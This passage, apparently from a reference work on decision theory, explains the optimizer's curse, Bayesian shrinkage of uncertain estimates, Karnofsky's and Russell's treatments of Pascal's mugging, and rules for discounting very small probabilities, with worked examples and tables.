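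So an agent with unreliable probabilities usually does better by using them as they are than by making them less precise. The tournament supports this claim about average accuracy for probabilities of a few per cent and upwards, but it doesn't show that acting on such probabilities is safe. A credence of one in a billion may carry real information, in that such events happen less often than those the agent gives one in a million, and still be too low or too high by a factor of 100. If the outcome has a utility of 100, an error of that size makes almost no difference to the act's expected utility. If the utility is 10¹², the error can make the act look almost 1,000 units better than it is, or almost 100,000 worse, and the agent has no record that would reveal the mistake.

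## Correcting estimates for one's own errors

An agent with no track record for its smallest credences can still consider how far off its estimates tend to be and adjust them before it acts. A rough estimate needs a larger adjustment than a careful one, and an estimate that the agent noticed because it was the highest of many needs a further adjustment for that selection, so lowering every estimate by the same percentage does not work.

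### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine an analyst comparing three options that are each worth 0. The errors in her estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so she is as likely to underrate an option as to overrate it. She recommends the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so a client who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

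Picking the highest of the three estimates introduces a bias, even though each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first when the analyst has overrated it. The bias grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook calculation in which the best-looking of 30 options, all worth 0, has an estimated value of about 2.

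Real options differ in value, which weakens the curse. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values lie an equal distance apart, but they printed the wrong figures for the average disappointment. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) gives the right ones:

| Distance between true values | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
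|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The first set of figures is close to what one gets by comparing the winning estimate with the true value of the *best* option. But the client receives the true value of the option the analyst *chose*, which may be worth less. With options one standard deviation apart, the analyst finds the best one nearly three times in four, but her client should still expect to be disappointed by more than half a standard deviation.

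Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that an agent's disappointment with its chosen option comes from an over-optimistic valuation, not a bad decision. If the analyst's errors are all the same size and she knows nothing else about the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. Gelman came to the problem through decision trees, in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. In their version, an agent will land in one of many situations and must pick between two acts in each. If it always picks the act with the higher estimated payoff and then averages those estimates, it will overestimate the value of the whole tree. This overestimate can lead to a bad decision one step earlier, when the agent decides whether to pay for the chance to enter the tree.

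Choices also go wrong when some estimates are more reliable than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50, which is exact. Each of the other labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. They read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label, 60, therefore gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

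The labels contain enough information to avoid this mistake. The nine labels have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about 71.5, and the difference between two such rolls has a variance of 66.5. The dice alone would therefore produce nearly all the spread in the labels, so the contents of the boxes probably differ very little.

### The shrinkage formula

To turn that observation into a number, suppose that before seeing any estimate the agent expects the true value v to follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ². The estimate x equals v plus an error with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible v, given x, is proportional to

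exp(−(v − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(x − v)² / 2σ²)

The first factor comes from the agent's prior expectations and the second from the estimate. Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, and its mean lies at the peak, where the two pulls balance:

(v − m)/τ² = (x − v)/σ²

Solving for v gives the corrected estimate:

m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, the fraction is 1/5, so an estimate of 10 becomes 2. The same estimate would become 5 if the error variance were 1, and 9.9 if it were 0.01.

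For the boxes, subtracting the dice's variance of 66.5 from the observed variance of 71.5 leaves a true variance of about 5. The labels average 48.6, so the estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 48.6 + 11.4 × 5/71.5, or about 49.4. This is less than the certain 50, so the agent should take the 50. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical modelling, because it uses the whole group of estimates to work out how far to trust each one.

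Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every estimate in this way before choosing, because the agent knows the estimates but not the true values. An unbiased estimate is right on average among cases with the same *true value*, while a shrunk estimate is right on average among cases with the same *estimates*. The option with the highest shrunk estimate is therefore, on average, as good as estimated. This result depends on the agent having the right prior and error variance.

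If every option has the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged and only corrects the value the agent expects. Shrinkage can change which option the agent chooses when some estimates are more reliable than others.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied shrinkage to charitable giving in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against donors who multiply rough guesses together, get an enormous benefit per dollar, and give accordingly. If such a donor could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but also guessed wildly that donating $1,000 to medical research would save two lives, she would apparently have to let the child drown.

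Karnofsky illustrates the remedy with a website that ranks beers. It adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66, so a beer with one glowing review stays near the average, while the score of a beer with hundreds of reviews depends mostly on those reviews. The same rule applied to restaurants would turn three reviews averaging 5 stars into a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 into 4.70. Ten is a judgement call. When the site apparently lowered the number, lesser-known beers displaced many at the top of the list.

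His more surprising result concerns claims whose error grows with their size. Measure the value of actions on a scale where the prior mean is 0 and the prior standard deviation is 1. Someone claims that an act is worth X, but the claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error has a standard deviation of X as well. The formula then gives

X × 1 / (1 + X²) = X / (X² + 1)

For large X this is just under 1/X, so the more the mugger promises, the less his offer is worth. Karnofsky contrasts this with the popular way of being cautious, which is to assume that an extravagant claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless and multiply it by 0.0001:

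| Claimed value X | Value after the 99.99% discount | Value after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

A fixed discount is too harsh on modest claims and far too lenient on wild ones. Will Crouch, of the charity-advice group Giving What We Can, argued in 2010 that a deworming charity would be an excellent choice even if it wasted 26% of its money, because the cost of a year of healthy life would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60. Allowing for waste doesn't address the chance that the $3.40 estimate is itself badly wrong. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that the organisation later found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates.

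Karnofsky's practical advice includes giving more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, which follows directly from the formula. In the example where 10 shrinks to 2, four independent estimates averaging 10 would reduce the error variance from 4 to 1 and raise the corrected value to 5. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 because the analysts used some of the same data, four estimates would raise the corrected value only to about 2.9, and adding more could not raise it above about 3.3.

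The philosopher Toby Ord, replying under the post, agreed that donors should shrink their estimates, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought Karnofsky had confused the aim of maximising expected value with the method of calculating it, and had given good reasons to reject only a bad method. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, answered that the practical objection was more general. He argued that expected value might be the right goal but the wrong thing to calculate, just as nobody would explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that the best charities may be many orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that people often can't recognise differences this large by intuition.

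Ord and Amodei shared a criterion but disagreed about a procedure. Smith and Winkler describe shrinkage as a calculation, which Karnofsky uses mainly to defend an intuition he trusts more than any formula. He says he would probably keep his objections if the formal argument failed. That makes his position hard to refute, but it also means that a donor can't use the formula to judge how much to trust the intuition.

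### What happens with heavy tails

In Karnofsky's model, a claim of X is never strong evidence, because a true value of X would make the claim only about 1.65 times as likely as a true value of 0, however large X is. The prior probability, however, falls steeply as X grows. On a standard bell curve, a value of 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than a value near 0, so it remains far less likely even after a claim of 10.

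Suppose instead that the agent expects a heavy tail, in which extreme values become rarer much more slowly. Let every act be worth at least 1, and let the chance that it is worth more than v be 1/v^1.5. The average act is then worth 3, but one in a thousand is worth more than 100. The two priors give very different corrections:

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Corrected value, bell-curve prior | Corrected value, heavy-tailed prior |
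|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 99.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 974,000 |

The third row supports Karnofsky. When the error is as large as the claim, the agent with the heavy-tailed prior ignores the claim and returns to the average of 3. So a wild guess has little influence under either prior, as long as the prior average is finite.

The last row shows the problem with his bell-curve prior. Somebody has measured an enormous benefit to within about 10%, yet an agent with this prior treats the act as worth almost nothing. Such an agent resists muggers only by also disregarding good evidence. An agent with a heavy-tailed prior takes such evidence into account, but a mugger who can produce something that looks like a careful measurement may persuade it.

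Karnofsky says that his analysis extends to quantities whose logarithm follows a bell curve, which allows for much larger differences between acts. It does, but if estimates tend to be off by some constant factor, the error on the logarithmic scale no longer grows with the claim. With the same weight of 1/5 and a prior centred on 1, a claim of 10¹⁰ shrinks to 10² and a claim of 10²⁰ shrinks to 10⁴. The discount is immense, but the larger claim is still worth more. These figures are medians, and the averages that an expected-utility calculation needs are higher. Guy Srinivasan, another commenter, noticed that the mathematics behind the post had confused medians with averages. His recalculation still produced very few large values when the error was big enough.

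Ord doubted that the logarithmic version fits the facts either. Some health programmes do harm, which a logarithm can't represent, and some save more money than they cost, so their benefit per dollar has no upper limit. He also denied that the logarithmic version was the right distribution for Pascal's mugger. Karnofsky disagreed about the mugger and thought most of his own argument did not need a particular distribution. That seems right for what he says about wild guesses, but not for his claim that a bigger promise is worth less.

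### Long shots with good evidence

People who defend giving to long-shot causes, such as preventing human extinction, have argued that these priors would have ruled out things that have already happened. Vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving efforts in rich countries. Under a bell curve, the chance of a result at least four standard deviations above the average is about one in 30,000, and the chance of one at least seven above it is less than one in 700 billion. Someone who held such a prior before the first vaccination campaigns would have had to conclude that the figures for vaccination were wrong.

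They also point out that evidence can overcome a low prior. When somebody reads out a hundred-digit number from a random number generator, her listeners believe her, even though the prior probability of that number was about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. So the important question about a long shot is how good the evidence is, and a small probability of success may rest on very good evidence. For example, the risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is estimated at roughly one in a million per century, based on evidence that such impacts occur about once in 100 million years.

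A third reply is that shrinkage can count the same doubts twice. If the analyst already lowered her estimate because similar projects had failed, a donor who shrinks it again for that reason will undervalue the project. The formula assumes that x is a raw measurement, but most published estimates mix measurement with judgement, and nobody records how much of each went in.

These replies succeed against the bell-curve prior. They do not justify the argument that "any chance at all, multiplied by so many lives, is enough", because an estimate with no evidence behind it shrinks to almost nothing under any of the priors above. The gap between long shots and ordinary charity may also be smaller than they imply. Saving a child from malaria may affect the far future too, in ways that a calculation of lives saved leaves out, and counting such effects for only one of the two causes unfairly favours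 that cause.

The harder problem for both sides is where to get the prior. David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's post, tried to infer one from a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease could save a life for $100. He assumed that a charity this cost-effective would be among the best 5%. The typical charity would then need about $260 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost by a factor of 10, and about $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000. No survey of charities had established which spread was right.

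Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticises the Bayesian remedy on broadly these lines. A "wrong-way reduction" replaces a hard problem with a harder one, and an agent that cannot estimate a charity's value may be even less able to estimate the distribution of all charities' values. The essay also observes that the curse affects informal judgements. A donor who compares causes by gut feeling is still picking the one that looks best under uncertainty, so refusing to calculate does not protect her from the curse.

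Another worry is that a corrected probability looks just like a well-founded one. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to the view that once an agent has adjusted a probability for its doubts, it should act on the result as it would on any other probability. Intuitively, an agent should be more hesitant when the reasoning behind a probability is weaker. Expected-utility theory partly accommodates this intuition. A poorly supported 50% is more likely to change after another week of research than the 50% of a fair coin, so the agent has more reason to wait and investigate. But if it must choose now and has included all its doubts in the number, the theory gives it no further reason to hesitate.

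### Pascal plans for the next mugger

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, applies the same idea to errors in estimates of probability rather than value. Pascal has traded his wallet for what he judged to be a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days. He values the wallet at one unit and each happy day at one unit, so he thinks he gave up one unit for an expected 100. His friend Arnauld asks him to plan for the next mugger. Pascal agrees to choose the plan with the highest expected utility by his current judgment, and to bind himself to it.

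If Pascal could trust himself to judge the next mugger's evidence correctly, planning ahead would change nothing, because he would plan to accept every offer that looked good at the time. But he may misjudge the evidence. If he estimates a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ when the correct one is 10⁻¹⁹, the bargain he accepted as worth 100 units is worth only 0.1.

Arnauld starts with two equally common types of mugger. High muggers have an evidential probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of keeping their word, and Low muggers 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he labels each one High or Low at random. Whichever label he gives, the average probability that the mugger will keep his word is therefore just over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger hears Pascal's estimate and offers a prize that makes the deal look 50% better than fair.

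If Pascal says High, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. At the average probability, that offer has an expected value of about 0.75 days, which is less than the wallet is worth, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he says Low, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to make the deal look equally good. The expected value is then about 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept. He therefore ends up paying only the muggers who seem less honest to him.

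Pascal should raise a surprisingly low estimate of the probability that the mugger will deliver the prize, because such an estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. This is ordinary shrinkage, though the advice sounds mad. The mugger has already made the prize large enough to offset the original estimate, so raising that estimate makes the offer's expected value even higher.

The correction also gives Pascal little protection. When he says High, it reduces his estimate by only about half, so an offer that looks 100 times better than fair still looks 50 times better. To refuse it, he would need reason to think that he greatly overestimates small probabilities.

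Arnauld finds a possible reason in the way people misjudge probabilities. He measures probabilities in log odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p). For tiny probabilities this is practically the exponent, so 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of about −16. If Pascal's errors on this scale follow a bell curve centred on zero, he is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. These errors don't cancel on the ordinary scale, so Pascal's estimates are too high on average. For example, if the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵, estimates of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ average 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

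### Recalculating the example

Arnauld then supplies numbers. The evidential probabilities of the muggers Pascal might meet have log odds with mean −16 and standard deviation 2, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of 3. The shrinkage formula gives an estimate of ℓ a weight of 4/(4 + 9) = 4/13, so the corrected log odds have mean

μ = −16 + (ℓ + 16) × 4/13

and variance V = (4 × 9)/(4 + 9) = 36/13, or about 2.77. Pascal needs the average *probability*, which is higher than 10^μ because high values count for more in an average. For tiny probabilities it is very nearly

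10^(μ + 1.151V)

where 1.151 is half the natural logarithm of 10. For an estimate of 10⁻¹², μ is −14.77 and 1.151V is 3.19. The result is 10^(−11.58), or 2.6 × 10⁻¹², which is higher than the estimate Pascal started with.

Russell's August 2022 draft, which seems to be the latest public version, gives very different figures. Putting the posterior precision (13/36, or about 0.36) where the variance (2.77) should be reproduces all three. The draft does not link to its code, so this explanation is an inference. The last column is this reference's own calculation.

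| Pascal's estimate | Correction in the 2022 draft | Correction using the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | cut about 5,000-fold | cut about 9-fold |
| 10⁻¹² | cut 225-fold | raised about 2.6-fold |
| 10⁻²⁰ | raised about 1,500-fold | raised about 900,000-fold |

The change reverses the draft's main practical advice. Arnauld tells Pascal that if he puts the probability that a mugger is honest at 10⁻¹², he should plan to resist an offer that looks 100 times better than fair. Once the formula includes the variance, that offer is about 260 times better than fair, and he should plan to take it. He should refuse a 100-fold offer only if his estimate is above about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Under the model's assumptions, about 2% of muggers will seem that honest to him, so he should plan to pay the other 98%.

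The typical mugger has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, but a few are much more trustworthy and bring the average up to about 4 × 10⁻¹². To correct his estimates, Pascal should lower those above this average and raise those below it. About nine in ten will be below it.

This is consistent with Arnauld's correct point that Pascal's estimates are too high on average. For a mugger whose correct probability is 10⁻¹⁶, a few extreme overestimates would make Pascal's average estimate more than a billion times too high. But when Pascal meets a mugger, he knows only his estimate, not the correct probability, and most estimates are not extreme. Smith and Winkler's distinction between what is right on average given the truth and what is right on average given the estimate also resolves this apparent contradiction.

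Russell concludes from the model that donors considering speculative projects should expect to overestimate small probabilities, and should scale their estimates down to compensate unless an estimate is surprisingly low. The recalculated example supports scaling down only for estimates that are high compared with the average probability of projects of that kind, and the size and direction of the correction depend on how widely those probabilities vary. If the standard deviation of the prior were 1 instead of 2, Pascal should cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² about 370-fold. If it were 3, he should raise it more than a thousandfold. A donor would have to know the spread of probabilities among projects that almost always fail, to within a factor of ten or so, before she could tell whether caution requires her to lower her estimate or raise it.

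### Errors about errors

An agent can sometimes measure its own reliability. If two analysts independently estimate the same set of quantities, the average squared difference between their figures is twice the error variance, so they can measure it without knowing the true values. The comparison does not reveal errors that both analysts make. For estimates that can eventually be checked against outcomes, such as a builder's costs or a forecaster's ordinary probabilities, a record of past errors is a better measure. There is no such record for credences of 10⁻¹², so Pascal's standard deviation of 3 is also a guess.

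Pascal raises a related objection to the two-type model. If he knows that his labels are worthless, he should treat "this mugger seems High to me" as a piece of evidence, recognize that it is uninformative, and keep his prior probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Arnauld grants that this might work when the labels are completely worthless. But in real life Pascal has some ability to judge people, so he must estimate how far to move from his prior, and he can get that estimate wrong. Correcting for that error requires another estimate, which he can also get wrong.

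This regress resembles the one about how long to think, and an agent can end it the same way, by adopting a rule. It need not do much harm if each layer of doubt is smaller than the last. Suppose Pascal's errors have a variance of 9, his errors about those errors add a quarter as much, and each further layer adds a quarter of the one before. Even with infinitely many layers, the total variance is only 12. But nothing guarantees that the layers get smaller, and with tiny probabilities an agent may well be less sure of its error rate than of its original estimate.

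Suppose Pascal somehow settles all this and arrives at a correction he trusts. For each estimate he might make, he plans to divide by some finite number, perhaps a trillion. The mugger then multiplies his offer by more than a trillion, and Pascal has to plan to accept. If the correction is larger, the mugger only has to offer more. Russell's Arnauld admits that allowing for error changes which rewards are large enough to tempt Pascal, but that some always will be.

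Karnofsky's mugger could not do this, because in his model the correction grows faster than the claim. Karnofsky's agent thinks acts of enormous value are so rare that doubling the promise more than halves its probability. Russell's Pascal instead thinks there is a fixed chance, however small, that he is dealing with a magician who can grant *any* finite number of happy days. Doubling the promise therefore doubles its expected utility, and a large enough promise will persuade him to hand over his wallet despite any finite allowance for his own mistakes.

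## Ignoring very small probabilities

Russell's mugger can overcome any correction that divides Pascal's estimate by a finite number, because he can promise a larger reward. But if Pascal treats every probability below some threshold as zero, promises of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁰⁰ happy days are equally worthless to him, as long as he thinks the probability of each being kept is below the threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, proposed this in the eighteenth century in response to the St Petersburg game, and small-probability discounting still has defenders.

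The agent keeps its credences and replaces the small ones with zero only while it makes a decision, so it need not believe that improbable things are impossible. If the mugger took Pascal on a tour of the world where he claims to have magic powers, Pascal could raise his credence and start to take the offer seriously. He could not do so if his credence were actually zero, because updating by Bayes' rule leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

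With a threshold in place, the mugger no longer gains by promising more, but he can gain a great deal by seeming more honest. Suppose the correct probability that he will pay is 10⁻¹⁶, and Pascal's errors have the standard deviation that Arnauld gave them, three powers of ten. If the threshold is 10⁻⁹, Pascal's estimate will still exceed it for about one such mugger in a hundred, and that mugger can then promise as large a prize as he likes.

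### Striking out improbable outcomes

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) classifies the possible rules and calls the simplest one naive discounting. Under this rule, the agent removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual.

If an agent ignores outcomes with probabilities below 10⁻³⁰ and utility equals money, the St Petersburg game is worth $99. The game ends on toss 99 with probability 1/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so the agent counts that outcome. It ends on toss 100 with probability about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the agent ignores that outcome and every longer run. Each of the 99 remaining outcomes contributes one dollar. Scaling up their probabilities to sum to 1 makes no visible difference.

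If an agent ignores outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, its decision depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident on a two-mile trip, and she ignores any outcome less likely than one in a billion. If she treats "an accident" as a single outcome, she counts it and fastens her seat belt. If she treats an accident on each inch of road as a separate outcome, each has a probability of less than one in ten billion, so she ignores them all and leaves the belt off.

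Kosonen considers a natural repair, treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. All equally bad accidents then count as one outcome. But Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a lottery that this repair doesn't help with. A machine picks a whole number from −1 to 998 at random and pays the player that many dollars. The average payout is $498.50, and the player can lose at most $1. Yet each payout has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so an agent that ignores probabilities below 1 in 500 ignores every payout and has nothing left to evaluate.

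Naive discounting can also penalise an improvement. Kosonen compares two gambles, using an unrealistically high threshold of 3% to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | Nothing | $10 | $100 | Value after striking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 49% | 50% | 1% | $5.05 |
| Gamble B | 49% | 49% | 2% | $5.00 |

Each gamble can be represented as a draw from 100 tickets. B is the same as A except that one $10 ticket pays $100 instead, so B is at least as good whichever ticket is drawn. The agent still prefers A because it ignores the $100 prize but counts the $10 prize it replaced.

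An agent might instead ignore improbable *states of the world*, but then its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the agent ignores states with a probability below 2%. Gamble A pays $1,000 on a 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Gamble B always pays $10. Gamble C pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise. The agent prefers A to B because it counts the 2% chance of $1,000, and it prefers B to C because it ignores the 1% chance. When it compares A with C, it has to treat 1 and 2 as separate states, since C pays differently on them. It therefore ignores both and prefers C, which pays $1 in the remaining states, where A pays nothing.

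### Capping the extremes

Kosonen's more plausible rules use the probability of an outcome *at least* as good as a given one, not the probability of that exact outcome. In stochastic discounting, the agent adds up expected utility step by step, as in the proof of the limit on regret, but stops when the probability of an outcome at least that good drops below the threshold. For losses, the agent works downward and stops when the probability of an outcome at least that bad drops below the threshold.

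For gamble B, the chance of winning at least $10 is 51%, which contributes $5.10. The chance of winning the next $90 is only 2%, so the agent stops there. Gamble A also comes to $5.10. The agent breaks the tie by comparing their ordinary expected utilities and correctly picks B. By this method the St Petersburg game is worth $101, because the longest runs now count as wins of 2¹⁰⁰ dollars instead of being ignored.

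Pruss's amendment works in a similar way. It caps good results at a level that the agent has at most half the threshold probability of exceeding. The other half is likewise used to set a floor under bad results. In the lottery, this changes the $998 prize to $997 and the $1 loss to zero, and the average stays at $498.50.

Tail discounting removes the extreme outcomes, whereas Pruss's method flattens them. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes probability equal to the threshold from each end, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. With a 3% threshold, 94% of each gamble's probability remains, and both gambles are worth about $5.11 before the tie-break.

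An agent can also apply a cap once, to its whole future. It considers every policy it could follow for the rest of its existence, caps each policy's best and worst results at the points where the ignored tails begin, and adopts the policy with the highest expected utility after capping.

All these rules require a decision about what to measure. Kosonen imagines someone with a 2% threshold choosing between a sure dollar and a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining $10. If she measures changes from what she has now, she ignores the loss and takes the gamble. If she measures final wealth and has $2,000 in the bank, even the unlucky result leaves her with $1,000. She is certain to have at least that much, so the rule doesn't ignore the bad result, and she takes the sure dollar. Measuring final results also weakens the protection against muggers. If a believer thinks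 she has a fair chance of heaven whatever she does, a vast reward is already too likely for the rule to ignore.

The caps in Pruss's rule move closer together as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 100% they meet at the median, the result the agent is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. An agent that ranked acts by their median utility would refuse every mugger with less than an even chance of delivering. It would also play Russian roulette for a dollar, with one bullet in six chambers, because the median result is to survive and collect the dollar.

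### Known odds and vague ones

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring very small probabilities on the ground that a person has only one life. Maximising expected utility can make her life likely to go badly in return for a tiny chance of something wonderful. Consider a choice between a sure 990 units of utility and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of gaining 1,000,000 units and a 99.9% chance of losing 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expected utility, 990.01. Someone who could take it millions of times would have a reason to, since the rare wins would make up for the losses, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose 10 units and forgo the sure 990.

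This argument for ignoring small chances works best when they are well below 1 in 30,000. If she took a one-in-a-thousand gamble every day for eighty years, or about 29,000 days, she would win about 29 times, often enough for the gambles to average out. With one-in-a-billion gambles, she would almost certainly never win. The argument is weaker for a donor or a government that cares about everyone, because other people are taking similar gambles and somebody will win.

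Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, argues that decision theory needs some tolerance, as a builder's plan does. A plan may call for a board 10.5 cm wide, give or take 2 mm, because any board within that range serves just as well. Smith proposes that for any lottery in any decision problem, there is a threshold probability above zero, and a rational agent need not consider outcomes less likely than that. He calls probabilities below this threshold rationally negligible. But the threshold may differ from problem to problem, and Kosonen notes that when a problem has finitely many outcomes, the threshold may be lower than the probability of every outcome. Smith's principle therefore lets an agent assign a finite value to the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many outcomes, but it doesn't give Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger, whose offer has only two.

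Another justification is based on the limits of the agent's evidence. In the Rethink Priorities essay *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Hayley Clatterbuck separates chances within a well-understood process from doubts about how the world works. The probability of a hundred tails in a row is tiny, but it can be calculated exactly. The probability that a mugger has magic powers reflects only the agent's uncertainty. She can't tell whether it is one in a billion or one in a trillion because her evidence is too coarse, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres is too coarse to tell 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm.

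Monton also uses this idea, and calls such probabilities amorphous. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a mugger will turn his $1 into $1 billion. If he keeps the dollar, a second mugger might come along with an honest offer of $2 billion. If the chance of this is above one in 2 billion, Pascal should wait. Nobody can judge whether it is, and there are countless other remote possibilities to compare. Monton recommends ignoring all of them, partly because people should not base life-changing decisions on figures that they would revise after a little more thought.

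Coarse evidence is a good reason to treat zero and one in a billion alike, but it doesn't show that the agent should act on zero. If all she can say is that the probability lies between zero and 1 in 900 million, she could just as well use the top or middle of the range. Rethink Priorities argues only that she may choose zero, and that she should decide which figure to use on practical grounds. One practical reason to choose zero is that acting on higher figures favours the least understood options, since a vaguer estimate leaves more room for an enormous payoff. Karnofsky's shrinkage also counters this bias, but more gradually.

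### Where to put the threshold

Defenders of small-probability discounting have disagreed widely about the threshold:

| Threshold | Where it comes from | Value of the St Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon: the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, which sensible people ignore | $13 |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet: the difference between the chances that men of 47 and of 37 die within a day | $17 |
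| About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton: worked back from the $50 he would pay for the game | $50 |

The last column gives the game's value after ignoring outcomes with probabilities below each threshold. Lowering the threshold by eleven orders of magnitude less than quadruples that value, so the disagreement over thresholds hardly matters for this game. It matters a great deal for a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, which Monton would count and Buffon would ignore.

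Monton accepts that the threshold varies from person to person. Such variation is reasonable when only the chooser's own money is at stake, but Kosonen finds it less reasonable for moral choices, where the question is which prospect is better for everyone.

Any threshold creates a jump in how the agent values chances on either side of it. If the threshold is one in a million, the agent prefers an exactly one-in-a-million chance of saving a thousand people to a 0.999999-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion. Kosonen points out that such an agent would give up a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small increase in probability, even though it adopted the rule to avoid worrying about small probabilities. Discounting probabilities gradually as they fall toward the threshold makes the jump smaller, but a larger prize can offset the discount. Treating the threshold as vague hides the jump but does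 not remove it.

The epistemic justification does better on this point. The principle of maximising expected utility applies however small the probability, but the agent stops following it when she has too little evidence to estimate the probability. She can take into account the one-in-38 chance of a number at roulette, or a much smaller chance that a physicist has measured, while ignoring a larger but vaguer one. Rethink Priorities admits that some arbitrariness remains, because the agent must still decide how vague a probability must be before she ignores it.

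### Better options that the rule overlooks

Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and an agent can fire a missile that has a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. She has a choice of two contracts, which are identical except that if the missile works, one pays her a billion dollars and the other pays her nothing. She should obviously sign the one with the reward. But if she ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, she ignores every case in which the contracts differ, and is indifferent between them.

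Monton would add a rule against choosing an option that is never better and sometimes worse. This settles the choice between the contracts, but it doesn't help the agent choose between two free launchers, one that works one time in a billion and one that works one time in 2 billion, because she treats both probabilities as zero. Kosonen's tie-break solves both cases by going back to ordinary expected utility, but it applies only to exact ties. If the better launcher costs one cent more, the agent takes the worse one, because a sure saving of one cent outweighs any benefit whose probability is below the threshold.

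Rethink Priorities allows an agent to consider a probability that she ignored in an earlier decision. If her evidence shows that one launcher is twice as reliable as the other, she has no epistemic reason to treat them alike, and she can pay the extra cent for the more reliable one.

### A billion missiles

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell uses the asteroid example to argue against ignoring very small probabilities. In his case, a billion people can each take a moderately costly action that would independently cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody acts and everyone dies. In Kosonen's version, each person can build one missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the asteroid. If everyone launches one and the chances of hitting are independent, the chance of at least one hit is about 63%.

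One reply is that people facing the same choice should assess it together, and ignore the chance of success only if it is negligible for the whole group. This still protects them from the mugger, because he either has magic powers or doesn't, so a billion people who pay him are hardly more likely to see a reward than one person who does.

But the agent then has to know which group she belongs to. Kosonen cites estimates that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the chance of an extinction-level pandemic this century by about 1 in 2.2 million, while a single gift of $10,000 would cut it by 1 in 50 trillion. If 25 million people each gave $10,000, the combined reduction would be well above a threshold of 1 in 100 million, but if only a thousand gave, it would be 1 in 50 billion, far below the threshold. A donor who has no idea how many others will give can't tell whether her own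 gift should count.

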